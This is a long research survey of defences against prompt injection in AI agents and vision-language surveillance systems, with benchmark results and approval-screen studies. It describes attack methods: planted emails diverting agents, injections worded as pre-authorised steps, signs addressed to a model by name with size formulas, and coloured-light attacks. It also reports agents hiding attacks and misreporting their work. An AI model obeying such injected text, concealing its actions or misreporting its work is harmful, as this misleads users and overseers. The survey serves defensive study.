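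Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, now an old model. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables let the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise block.

Two decisions made it easier to reach zero successful attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels necessarily covered the attacks in the test. A company has to work out for itself which fields a stranger can write to. Costa and colleagues also discounted a few cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks. In some, the policy had blocked the action, but in others the agent had sent a Slack message that the policy allowed, or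 the attack had changed a text without changing what the agent did.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right next step depends on what the agent reads.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Next step depends on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
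| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50 per cent of tasks and the unprotected agent 84 per cent. FIDES lost about 24 of those 34 percentage points before any policy applied, largely because GPT-4o handled the hidden variables badly and sometimes confused their names. Better models should recover much of this. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent. The policies cause the remaining loss, and a more capable model can recover only the part it can plan around. In many banking tasks, for example, the agent must read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids when a stranger could have written the file.

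Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing a protected agent that may never ask for help with an unprotected one that acts without restriction, because in practice companies make unprotected agents get a person's approval before doing anything consequential. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without needing approval. An ordinary agent on o3-mini finished 24.3 per cent when it had to ask before every consequential action, and 35.5 per cent when it had to ask only if a label check failed. FIDES finished 50.1 per cent, and Prudentia, a new version in which the planning model knows the policies and takes them into account, finished 59.1 per cent.

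Before opening an email, Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for it. If the email lists ten tasks, the user then confirms once instead of ten times. But Prudentia relabels the whole email as trusted, including any instructions the user didn't notice.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate websites, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because planted instructions could no longer distract its planning model. However, the users in WASP want only to comment on a post or upvote it, and the agent can do either without reading the post.

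### Harder tests in 2026

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers, 41 of them about defences. They judged that 34 of the 41 defences can't, on their own, handle tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads. They placed CaMeL in that group and FIDES among the seven exceptions. They argued that existing benchmarks contain few such tasks, so a defence that ignores outside content looks better than it would in use.

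Their own benchmark, AgentPI, pairs such tasks with attacks designed for them. For example, a user might tell the agent to take one action if a condition holds and another if it doesn't, and the attacker plants a false fact that leads it to take the wrong one. In another example, the agent has to find the lowest figure in a list, and the planted text makes it pick the highest.

Wang and colleagues tried eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. One of them, Progent, checks every tool call against rules about what the task needs. It nearly eliminated attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool, but hardly reduced those that corrupted a value or a comparison. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30 per cent of its tasks when nobody was attacking. Another defence, Task Shield, has a second model judge whether each action serves the user's goal. With it, the agent took 3.1 times as long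 as with no defence. None of the eight combined high trustworthiness, by which Wang and colleagues mean security and explainability, with high utility and low latency.

Results from one small, outdated model can't show that this trade-off is unavoidable, and the eight defences didn't include CaMeL or FIDES. The failures on corrupted values are more informative, because they have the same cause as the swap of Bob's file. A rule about which tools may run can't detect a wrong value in a call it permits.

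Narisetty and colleagues warn that the designs which act outside the model have mostly faced fixed tests, as had the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues got past. As a first, harder test, they attacked Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent relies on a language model to write some of its rules, so they wrote injections that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping that the model writing the rules would permit it.

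Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adapted attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent. Progent cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 per cent.

An attacker can keep rewording an email until it gets past a detector, but rewording doesn't help against a correct label, because the email remains untrusted whatever its wording. An adaptive attacker would do better to look for missing labels, permissive policies and anything the security proof doesn't cover.

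### What the theorems assume

Costa and colleagues prove that tracking labels, as FIDES does, can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that no step an agent takes copies a secret to a place where the attacker can see it. Formally, let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the user's data that differ only in their secrets and so look identical to the attacker, and let g be the combined effect of the agent's steps in a given run. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to look identical to the attacker too.

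The property covers what the steps do but not which steps the agent chooses. Suppose an assistant opens one web page if a salary is above £50,000 and a different page if it isn't. Neither address contains the salary, but whoever runs the two pages can tell whether it is above £50,000. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks through such side channels in their own system, one of them by triggering an error. The proof for FIDES also assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody has tampered with the user's request, the developer's prompt or the tool descriptions.

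Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a definition that asks what an injection adds to the attacker's knowledge. A calendar assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free discloses private data by design, and a strict definition of secrecy would reject it. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it meets this condition:

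- whenever one attack on the real agent would produce visibly different results for two possible secrets, some input to the reference agent would also produce visibly different results for those two secrets.

An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar passes, because an ordinary meeting request would also have obtained it, but one that makes it send a password-reset code fails, because no meeting request would have.

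Dongol's main result, the fence theorem, covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. Such an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if software withdraws every tool that an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read and never restores those tools. The timing matters because an agent that reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send leaves a gap in which the injection can send the secret. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the theorem and the verdicts on 25 small example agents, some secure and some not.

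The theorem rests on these assumptions about the attack:

- Each injection causes a single tool call and not a series of dependent steps.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the software's refusals.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of outgoing messages, but not their timing.
- The run ends, or else meets a further technical condition.

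Separating the plan from the content also requires the surrounding software to meet several conditions. Every tool call and every read must pass through the control software, the attacker must not be able to see refusals, and a new session must clear everything the model retained from untrusted text. Showing an answer to the user must have no effect that the attacker can observe. Copilot would have failed that condition during the EchoLeak attack, because displaying an answer could load an image from the attacker's server. Outsiders must also be unable to write to any source treated as trusted, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from anyone.

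The theory does not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, because there is no fixed plan to compare them with. The ordinary agent loop described at the start of this report is one such agent. The theory also does not cover harm that involves no leak, such as deleted mail.

An agent can also meet the definition of relative security and still leak a secret. Suppose a service lets a caller guess a PIN once and replies "right" or "wrong". If an injection makes the agent reveal the entire PIN, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two PINs there is a guess that would have told them apart. Software that refuses every action also counts as secure under this definition. An assistant that loses its sending tool when it opens an email can't answer that email, and Dongol notes that developers have to check separately whether the agent can still do its job.

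### Harm that passes every check

None of these guarantees covers a false summary. In FIDES, an email can contain instructions that make the quarantined model write an empty summary, which the planning model will pass on without seeing it. CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks that only change text. A policy could require everything in an outgoing message to be trusted, but no summary of a stranger's email could meet that standard. A Dual LLM design therefore gives no more protection than an ordinary summariser to the office manager who pays a fake invoice because her assistant called it urgent.

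A policy can also allow an action it should block. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if the decision to send it is trusted or the recipients are already allowed to read it. Users can therefore share a file with someone new, since their own request authorises it. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message, which is sensible for a summary of a web search. If a developer combined the two rules and treated attachments like message text, the payroll would go to Bob, because the user did ask for a message to Bob and nothing would check how the assistant had picked the file.

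Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that an attacker could exploit a rule that exempts messages to colleagues from checks. Even if no data leaves the company, the attacker could send a colleague a request to approve something or ignore an alert, much as someone attempted in the October invoice fraud.

Mistakes in labels can be harder to notice than mistakes in policies. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed form of FIDES, data is treated as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, because a forgotten label would then make a task fail instead of letting an attack succeed. Willison worries about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies. After two decades of working on application security, he says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

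### A partial version in Chrome

Google has built part of this separation into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. The Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design, and Google Cloud lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

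Chrome's planning model reads the pages, however, and Parker acknowledges that this leaves it open to injection. Hostile text never reaches the planner in CaMeL, but it can steer Chrome's planner, and the defence then depends on another model's judgement. That model might well approve an action that matches the user's goal but contains a wrong value.

Chrome also has a fixed rule, enforced by software, that allows web addresses written by the model only if they are known and public, much like OpenAI's link check. Google also designed separate lists of the sites an agent may read and the sites it may act on, which would limit where a hijacked agent could send data. The first release used a single list for both.

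Moving a browser to the full design would be difficult. Narisetty and colleagues classify CaMeL as a system that requires developers to rewrite the agent. A browsing agent also has to see a page to know what it can click. Prudentia handled this on WASP by hiding users' posts and leaving the site's own buttons visible. That works if the site's operator is honest, but Chrome's agent may visit a page where the attacker also wrote the buttons.

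## When human approval and review help

CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two both require human approval when software can't establish that an action is safe. This protects a mailbox only if the reviewer sees the action the agent will actually take, has some basis for judging it, gets few enough requests to read each one, and can still stop the action. Approval also covers only what the agent proposes. An email assistant can leave an urgent message out of a summary without asking for permission, and a guard who reviews camera alerts won't see an incident the system failed to flag.

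### Seeing the real action

A person reviewing an agent's request can see the right recipient and still miss a leak. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so they would need to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

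Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
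| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The last screen only rearranged the facts. Its estimated benefit was 7.9 percentage points, but the true effect could be zero. Even with that screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as people who saw only a short description.

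The facts on the approval screen have to come from the software that runs the tools, because a hijacked agent can describe a theft as a routine reply. The software also has to ask again if the agent changes the recipient after approval. Real prompts often give people much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command without its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

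### Grounds for judging it

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a mail agent leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. The researchers didn't tell participants to look for attacks. Of those who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed anything unusual. A constant reminder beside the agent's answers raised this to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 per cent. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so it would not help against an attack that the software failed to detect.

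Technical experts did no better than other participants. With the disclaimer alone, 6.8 per cent of them noticed something, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues think the experts judged the quality of the agent's work but trusted its process without checking it.

People who miss a problem usually feel sure of their judgement. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines how people oversee agents on software tasks with hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they resolved it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display that people use to check an agent's work.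 With the new display, their 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

An approver needs information that didn't come from the agent to check a request against. An office manager who receives new bank details for a supplier can confirm them by calling the number on an old invoice. If she has only the assistant's summary of a fraudulent email, she is judging the request by the attacker's own claims.

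### Being asked too often

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they do object to some kinds of request.

Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which can replace permission requests, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

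Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, which shows how little a distracted reviewer adds. However, Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, so a careful owner might do better.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

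Many users switch off approval requests. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had let the agent act without asking. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

People who set rules for an agent in advance may still approve excessive actions when it asks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of these excessive actions. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting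 and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about.

The second group saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, so fewer interruptions didn't make people stricter. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The groups also weren't judging quite the same requests, because the rules had already settled some of them. "Never" rules blocked actions without anyone having to review them, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules.

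### Stopping it in time

Summer Yue's messages didn't stop her agent from deleting her email. A reliable stop control has to work outside the model, by cutting off its access to tools. OpenAI offers a Watch Mode for supervising ChatGPT's agent, but an agent can send a message faster than a person can read it. Pausing the agent before each dangerous action is therefore safer than watching it.

Software can enforce that pause. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitoring software to block actions that it judged unsafe or couldn't assess, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. But the pause has to come before the first harmful step. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot leaked data by displaying an answer, before the employee had anything to approve.

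### When the agent asks a question

A model can also consult the user unprompted. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that, after an update, the agent detected the injection and asked the user what to do.

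In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) built an automated attacker and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which broke a test designed for immediate action. They suggest that training models to seek confirmation before sensitive operations may be an effective defence, but they didn't test what the model would do once someone had answered.

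*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that asking the user for missing information can make an agent much easier to attack. The researchers built 728 scenarios from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one version of each scenario, the user gives complete instructions and the attack arrives in data from a tool, such as an email. In the other, the instructions lack a necessary detail that the agent can't look up, such as the recipient, so the agent has to ask the user. The reply contains both the missing detail and the attacker's instructions. The task, the attacker's goal and the scoring are the same in both versions.

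The attack success rate rose from 1.8 to 34.0 per cent for OpenAI's o3, from 2.2 to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 11.1 to 63.1 per cent for Kimi K2.5. It stayed near zero for Claude Opus 4.7. Filtering planted instructions out of the reply only reduced the rate for Gemini 3 Flash to 27.0 per cent.

This comparison changes both whether the agent has asked a question and where the attack arrives. To separate these effects, Sehwag and colleagues also tested agents that had asked a question but received the attack in ordinary tool data. The increase was only 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points for the Gemini models and about zero for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, while some other models became harder to attack. Most of the added danger therefore comes from an outsider's text getting into the reply. Someone who can only send email can't insert text there if the user types the answer in the assistant's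 own window, but they might succeed if the user pastes in part of the hostile email or if other software relays the reply.

So the two findings are compatible, and the form of the question matters. "Shall I send this file to this address?" needs only a yes or no button, which leaves no room for planted instructions. "Who should receive it?" needs more, but the assistant can offer a choice from the user's contacts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the content, for example by telling the agent to do whatever an email says. Asking the user may remove this weakness, provided the answer really comes from them.

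### The comparison with a human assistant

OpenAI says it wants people to trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". The argument for this comparison is that people also fall for scams, yet employers still rely on them in limited roles. OpenAI advises developers to give an agent the same controls that a human would face in its position. It expects the most intelligent models to eventually resist social engineering better than people do, though they may be too expensive for some uses.

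In the comments on Schneier on Security, the reader who defended AI assistants argued that technology only has to appear nearly as good as the people doing a task. Schneier replied that the kinds of mistakes matter as well as their number. Another commenter, Jay, gave the example of a human assistant who receives a request like the one in Schneier's hostile email. At worst, Jay would expect the assistant to ask him whether it was all right.

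Chen and colleagues found that some of their attacks contained a recurring pattern based on the word "allelujah", which no employer would think to warn an assistant about. The pattern worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in up to 70 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. Employers know to watch a clerk who is new, tired or easily flattered, but they have no comparable sense of when a model will fail.

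Critics also point out that an attacker can reuse a successful attack. A fraudster who deceives one clerk has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious, but the same email may work on every assistant that runs the same model. It may also work on other models, though not reliably. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks developed on GPT-5-nano succeeded 45.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4o mini but only 1.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Repairs can spread just as widely. After discovering new attacks, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a model trained against them, and no employer could retrain every clerk that way. The danger is greatest after an attacker finds a weakness and before the developer repairs it, when many users can suffer the same loss at once.

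The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison misleading because people can learn to spot scams, while prompt injection is a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. This overstates the difference, since developers also train models to resist attacks. The Decoder argues more convincingly that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. Willison says he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust. One of Schneier's commenters noted that human assistants, unlike AI systems, can go to prison or pay restitution.

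Liability gives people a reason to be careful and gives a victim someone to claim from, though it wouldn't stop an honest human assistant from being deceived. With an AI agent, both benefits depend on whether the law or a contract makes its provider or the employer pay. The same commenter observed that lawyers who submitted court cases invented by AI had so far taken the blame themselves.

### Logs, delayed sending and undo

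After an attack, a log can show which emails the agent read, which tools it called and with what inputs, and what the user saw before approving. The agent's own account can't replace the log, because an injection can succeed without leaving any visible trace in the agent's final answer, as *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) shows. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it was concealed in this way. Agents also misreport their work when there is no attack. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, an agent ordering food recorded that it had put three items in the basket when the basket held two, and the participant believed it.

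The log has to be kept where the agent can't alter it, since an attacker may order the agent to delete the evidence, as in Schneier's example. An investigator can use the log to find out who received a leaked file and warn them, but not to get the file back.

Delayed sending gives the user a chance to act before the harm occurs. Suppose outgoing mail waits for d minutes and the user looks at the outbox every T minutes. If d is shorter than T and the message could arrive at any point between two looks, the chance that the user looks in time is

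d / T.

If the assistant's emails are delayed by ten minutes and the user checks once an hour, the user has a one in six chance of seeing a given email before it goes out, and still has to recognise that something is wrong. Holding overnight mail until the user releases it in the morning guarantees a chance to look, but the assistant can then no longer reply at night. The delay also has to cover web requests and shared files, or an attacker will use those instead.

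Actions are easiest to undo when they affect things the user controls. Claude Code can edit files within a project without asking, partly because version control keeps earlier versions, so people can review and reverse the changes. Anthropic rates harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 is something like leaking a company's entire source code. In a mailbox, moving a message to another folder is near the bottom of that scale, and emailing out the payroll is much higher.

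Undoing an action can't reverse what other people have already learned or done. Marking a hidden message as unread doesn't help if the deadline it mentioned has passed, and changing a password doesn't recover mail that an attacker copied with the old one. The user in OpenAI's demonstration could write to withdraw the resignation, but the chief executive would already have read it. An assistant can therefore file and label mail without asking, so that the user can focus on the few requests to send, share or pay.

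## How text and objects in a scene mislead AI surveillance

An email agent usually does harm by acting, so a person or software can check the action first. An AI surveillance system can also do harm by not acting, such as by failing to report someone climbing a fence on camera. The person with the sign in Schneier's traffic example wanted this kind of failure, and most of the email safeguards do little to prevent it.

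Organisations buy these systems because hardly anyone watches their cameras. Shikhar Shrestha, who runs the security company Ambient.ai, says in Security Business' *The Machine That Watches Everything* (2026) that a customer with even 50 cameras isn't really watching them in real time. When thieves stole crown jewels worth more than $100 million from the Louvre in October 2025, the cameras filmed them, but the control room had too few screens to show every feed. According to Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward*, guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right feed, and the thieves needed less than seven. An AI system that misses some intruders can still be much better than unwatched screens, but the risk is greater when it also decides which alarms staff can skip.

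### From camera to alarm

In a current system, cameras produce continuous video, and software often passes on only some of the frames because analysing them all would take too much computing power. A vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, receives these frames with an instruction, such as to report anyone in the car park after closing time. It returns a description or a verdict, and depending on that answer, the system alerts a guard, speaks a warning through a loudspeaker, calls the police, locks the doors if it controls them, or does nothing.

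Verkada, which makes security cameras, sells a system that gives intruders spoken warnings. Verkada's *Announcing AI-Powered Deterrence* (2025) describes an example in which a camera detects a person after hours and a loudspeaker plays a message the customer wrote in advance. If the person stays, a model writes a new message that mentions their clothes, and then a final warning. If the person still doesn't leave, the system raises an alarm, which can start a siren and bring the police. Verkada announced the feature in November 2025, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada Rolls Out Smart Deterrence System That Adapts Over Time* (2026) reports that it uses large vision, audio and language models. Verkada also offers it on intercoms, which many schools and warehouses already have. Company representatives told Security Management that if an intruder ignores the first warning, the system can assess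 the situation and choose the next step itself.

The spoken warnings would also let an intruder find out immediately whether a disguise or a sign fools the system. An intruder who hears a voice describe their backpack knows the system has seen them, and one who hears nothing can infer that it probably hasn't.

Ambient.ai's system raises its own alarms and also checks alarms from door sensors. The company says its model runs on computers at the customer's site, processes every frame, and watches for 150 to 200 kinds of threat. The company's white paper, *Cleared Is Not Secured*, explains that a door raises a "forced open" alarm when it opens without a valid badge and a "held open" alarm when it stays open too long. In the large majority of cases, someone has just walked out or is holding the door for a delivery. For each alarm, the software fetches the matching video and the model classifies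 what happened. If the model classifies the alarm as false, the software clears it before any person sees it.

### Why the email safeguards fit badly

Much of the protection for an email assistant, including Meta's Rule of Two and OpenAI's link check, restricts what it can send or do. A burglar doesn't need a surveillance system to send anything or call any tool, because the burglar wants it not to send an alert. Taking away the system's ability to communicate would help the burglar by preventing it from sending one.

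Separating the model that reads hostile content from the model that acts doesn't help surveillance much. In designs such as CaMeL, a hijacked reading model can't choose the actions, but it can still give a false answer. An email assistant can do a lot of useful work despite that weakness. A surveillance system's purpose is to answer questions such as "is there an intruder?", and the attacker wants to change that answer.

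A mail system can verify that a message came from a colleague's account and give it more authority than a stranger's. A surveillance system has no such check on what it sees, since anyone could have put up the notice on the wall, parked the van or bought the uniform. Applying the labels from FIDES, Microsoft's system for tracking the origin of data, would not solve this. If all footage were labeled untrusted, the rule against acting on untrusted data would stop the system from ever calling a guard, and if it were labeled trusted, the rule would not block actions prompted by a planted notice or a fake uniform.

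Human approval fails for a simpler reason. When the system misses an event, the guard has nothing to approve. In the Gray Swan scenario where an assistant hid an urgent message, the message stayed in the mailbox, where its owner might still find it. A missed event may also be on video, but few people look through last night's footage.

Some attackers want the opposite, a false alarm that draws guards to the wrong gate, empties a building or gets a particular person stopped. The email safeguards work better here, because the system has to propose an action that someone can check. But the check only helps if its result determines whether anyone responds. On 20 October 2025, police came to Kenwood High School in Maryland after a gun detector made by Omnilert reportedly mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's staff normally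 review an alert before it reaches the school, and school officials then decide whether to involve the police. Someone had already cancelled this alert, but four teenagers allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that officers still arrived with guns drawn, made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. Nobody had tried to fool the camera, but a person who did could cause the same harm.

False alarms can also lead operators to miss real threats. Security Business notes that operators learn to ignore video alerts when too many are false. An attacker could set off harmless alerts at one camera every night for a week, then break in on the eighth night, when operators might ignore the alert.

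### Signs that a model obeys

Schneier's sign was hypothetical in 2024. In January 2026, Ling, Hu and colleagues tested the idea in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They printed instructions on ordinary objects, such as a paper bag, and placed them where a camera would see them. Their attacker knew little about the system beyond its name, and couldn't query it or see what its user had asked. An attack succeeded if the system's answer contained the word that the printed instructions specified.

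A sign misled more models when it addressed them by name. The researchers told four models that they were called Nova and asked them to count traffic lights in a picture. A sign ordering any reader to answer "No" worked on ChatGPT and Claude but not on Doubao or Gemini. The sign worked on all four when it was addressed to Nova and on none when it was addressed to Bob.

The main tests used ten models, most of them from 2024, in simulated streets and buildings. In most combinations of model and task, the model followed the text in the scene more than 70 per cent of the time, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did so only 16 to 35 per cent of the time. In the street scenes, GPT-4o followed the text 92 per cent of the time when the object carrying it filled 13 per cent of the image, but 8 per cent of the time when the object filled 3 per cent.

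Ling and colleagues then put a camera on a small ground vehicle that a model was steering. The signs still worked 55 to 97 per cent of the time at night, but only 3 to 31 per cent of the time at a viewing angle of 60 degrees. A surveillance camera high on a wall often sees signs at a steep angle too, unless the attacker tilts them towards the lens. The vehicle could also drive closer until a sign was readable, which a fixed camera can't do. Ling and colleagues mention surveillance as a use for these models but didn't test it.

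In *Devil in the Lens* (July 2026), a similar study of wearable cameras, Li, Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on more than 200 photographs of indoor scenes taken with Meta's smart glasses. In one of the six tasks, the user asks whether the path ahead is safe, which is close to what a guard would ask. A notice near some stairs tells the model to answer that the road is flat. With bright photographs taken within two metres, Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave this false answer every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 about 62 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash never did, although signs made it give wrong directions in 54 per cent of another set of photographs.

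The table compares the effect of distance in the two studies. The smart-glasses figures are averages over different kinds of task.

| Model | Camera | 1 m | 2 m | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ground vehicle | 93% | 91% | 36% at 5 m |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ground vehicle | 99% | 98% | 28% at 5 m |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Ground vehicle | 81% | 67% | 5% at 5 m |
| GPT-4o | Smart glasses | 26% | 5% | 0% at 2.5 m |
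| Claude Sonnet 4 | Smart glasses | 14% | 0% | 0% at 2.5 m |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Smart glasses | 67% | 50% | 29% at 2.5 m |

At two metres, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 91 per cent of the time in Ling and colleagues' study and 5 per cent in Li and colleagues'. Part of the gap is probably due to scoring, because Ling and colleagues only looked for a particular word, while Li and colleagues used stricter criteria for each task. In their navigation task, for instance, an attack counted as a failure if the model gave the wrong direction but mentioned the sign as its source. The signs, tasks and cameras also differed. Neither rate applies to a camera ten metres above a loading bay.

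A rough calculation shows how large a sign would have to be there. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues, at the technology company Cisco, rendered 1,000 harmful requests as plain images of text, 1,024 pixels wide, and gave them to four models. The models began to read the text reliably at a font size of about 8 to 10 pixels. If a camera has a horizontal field of view θ and the model receives an image W pixels wide, then text that must be n pixels high at a distance d needs a real height of about

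h = n × 2d × tan(θ/2) / W.

With a 90-degree view and an image 1,024 pixels wide, 10-pixel text is about 20 centimetres high at ten metres. A sharper camera makes the attack easier, because 5 centimetres is enough if the system passes on the full 3,840-pixel width of a 4K image. These are minimum sizes, since Cisco's text was black on white and seen straight on. Heavy blur cut the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.7 per cent, and a rotation of 30 degrees roughly halved it for three of the four models. An attacker is therefore more likely to use a banner or the side of a van than a badge.

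One defence is to remove text before the model sees the image. Ling and colleagues found that masking all text worked best, but it also hid the signs that a navigation system needs. When they masked only suspicious keywords, many attacks got through because the instructions could be written without them. Li and colleagues had a language model score each piece of text and blurred whatever looked like an instruction. On the stairs task, this cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 15 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 62 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. They call the defence a prototype. Masking should do less harm in surveillance, because a camera system needs written text less than a navigator does. But an intruder might wear a coat covered in instructions so that the filter blurs the intruder. It would be safer to leave the image unaltered and alert a guard when such text appears,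 since a notice addressed to an AI is itself suspicious.

### Attacks without words

Masking text does not stop attacks that use no text. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) showed that a triangle of coloured light can make a model misidentify an object. A search program tried different positions, sizes, colours and shapes for the triangle and kept those that most reduced the model's confidence in the right answer.

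Adding the triangle to 300 photographs of everyday objects lowered the accuracy of four image classifiers from 93–98 per cent to 11–36 per cent. Among models that answer questions, LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, fell from 64 to 26 per cent correct on the altered images. An earlier attack that imitates natural light lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the triangle's design matters far more than the presence of light.

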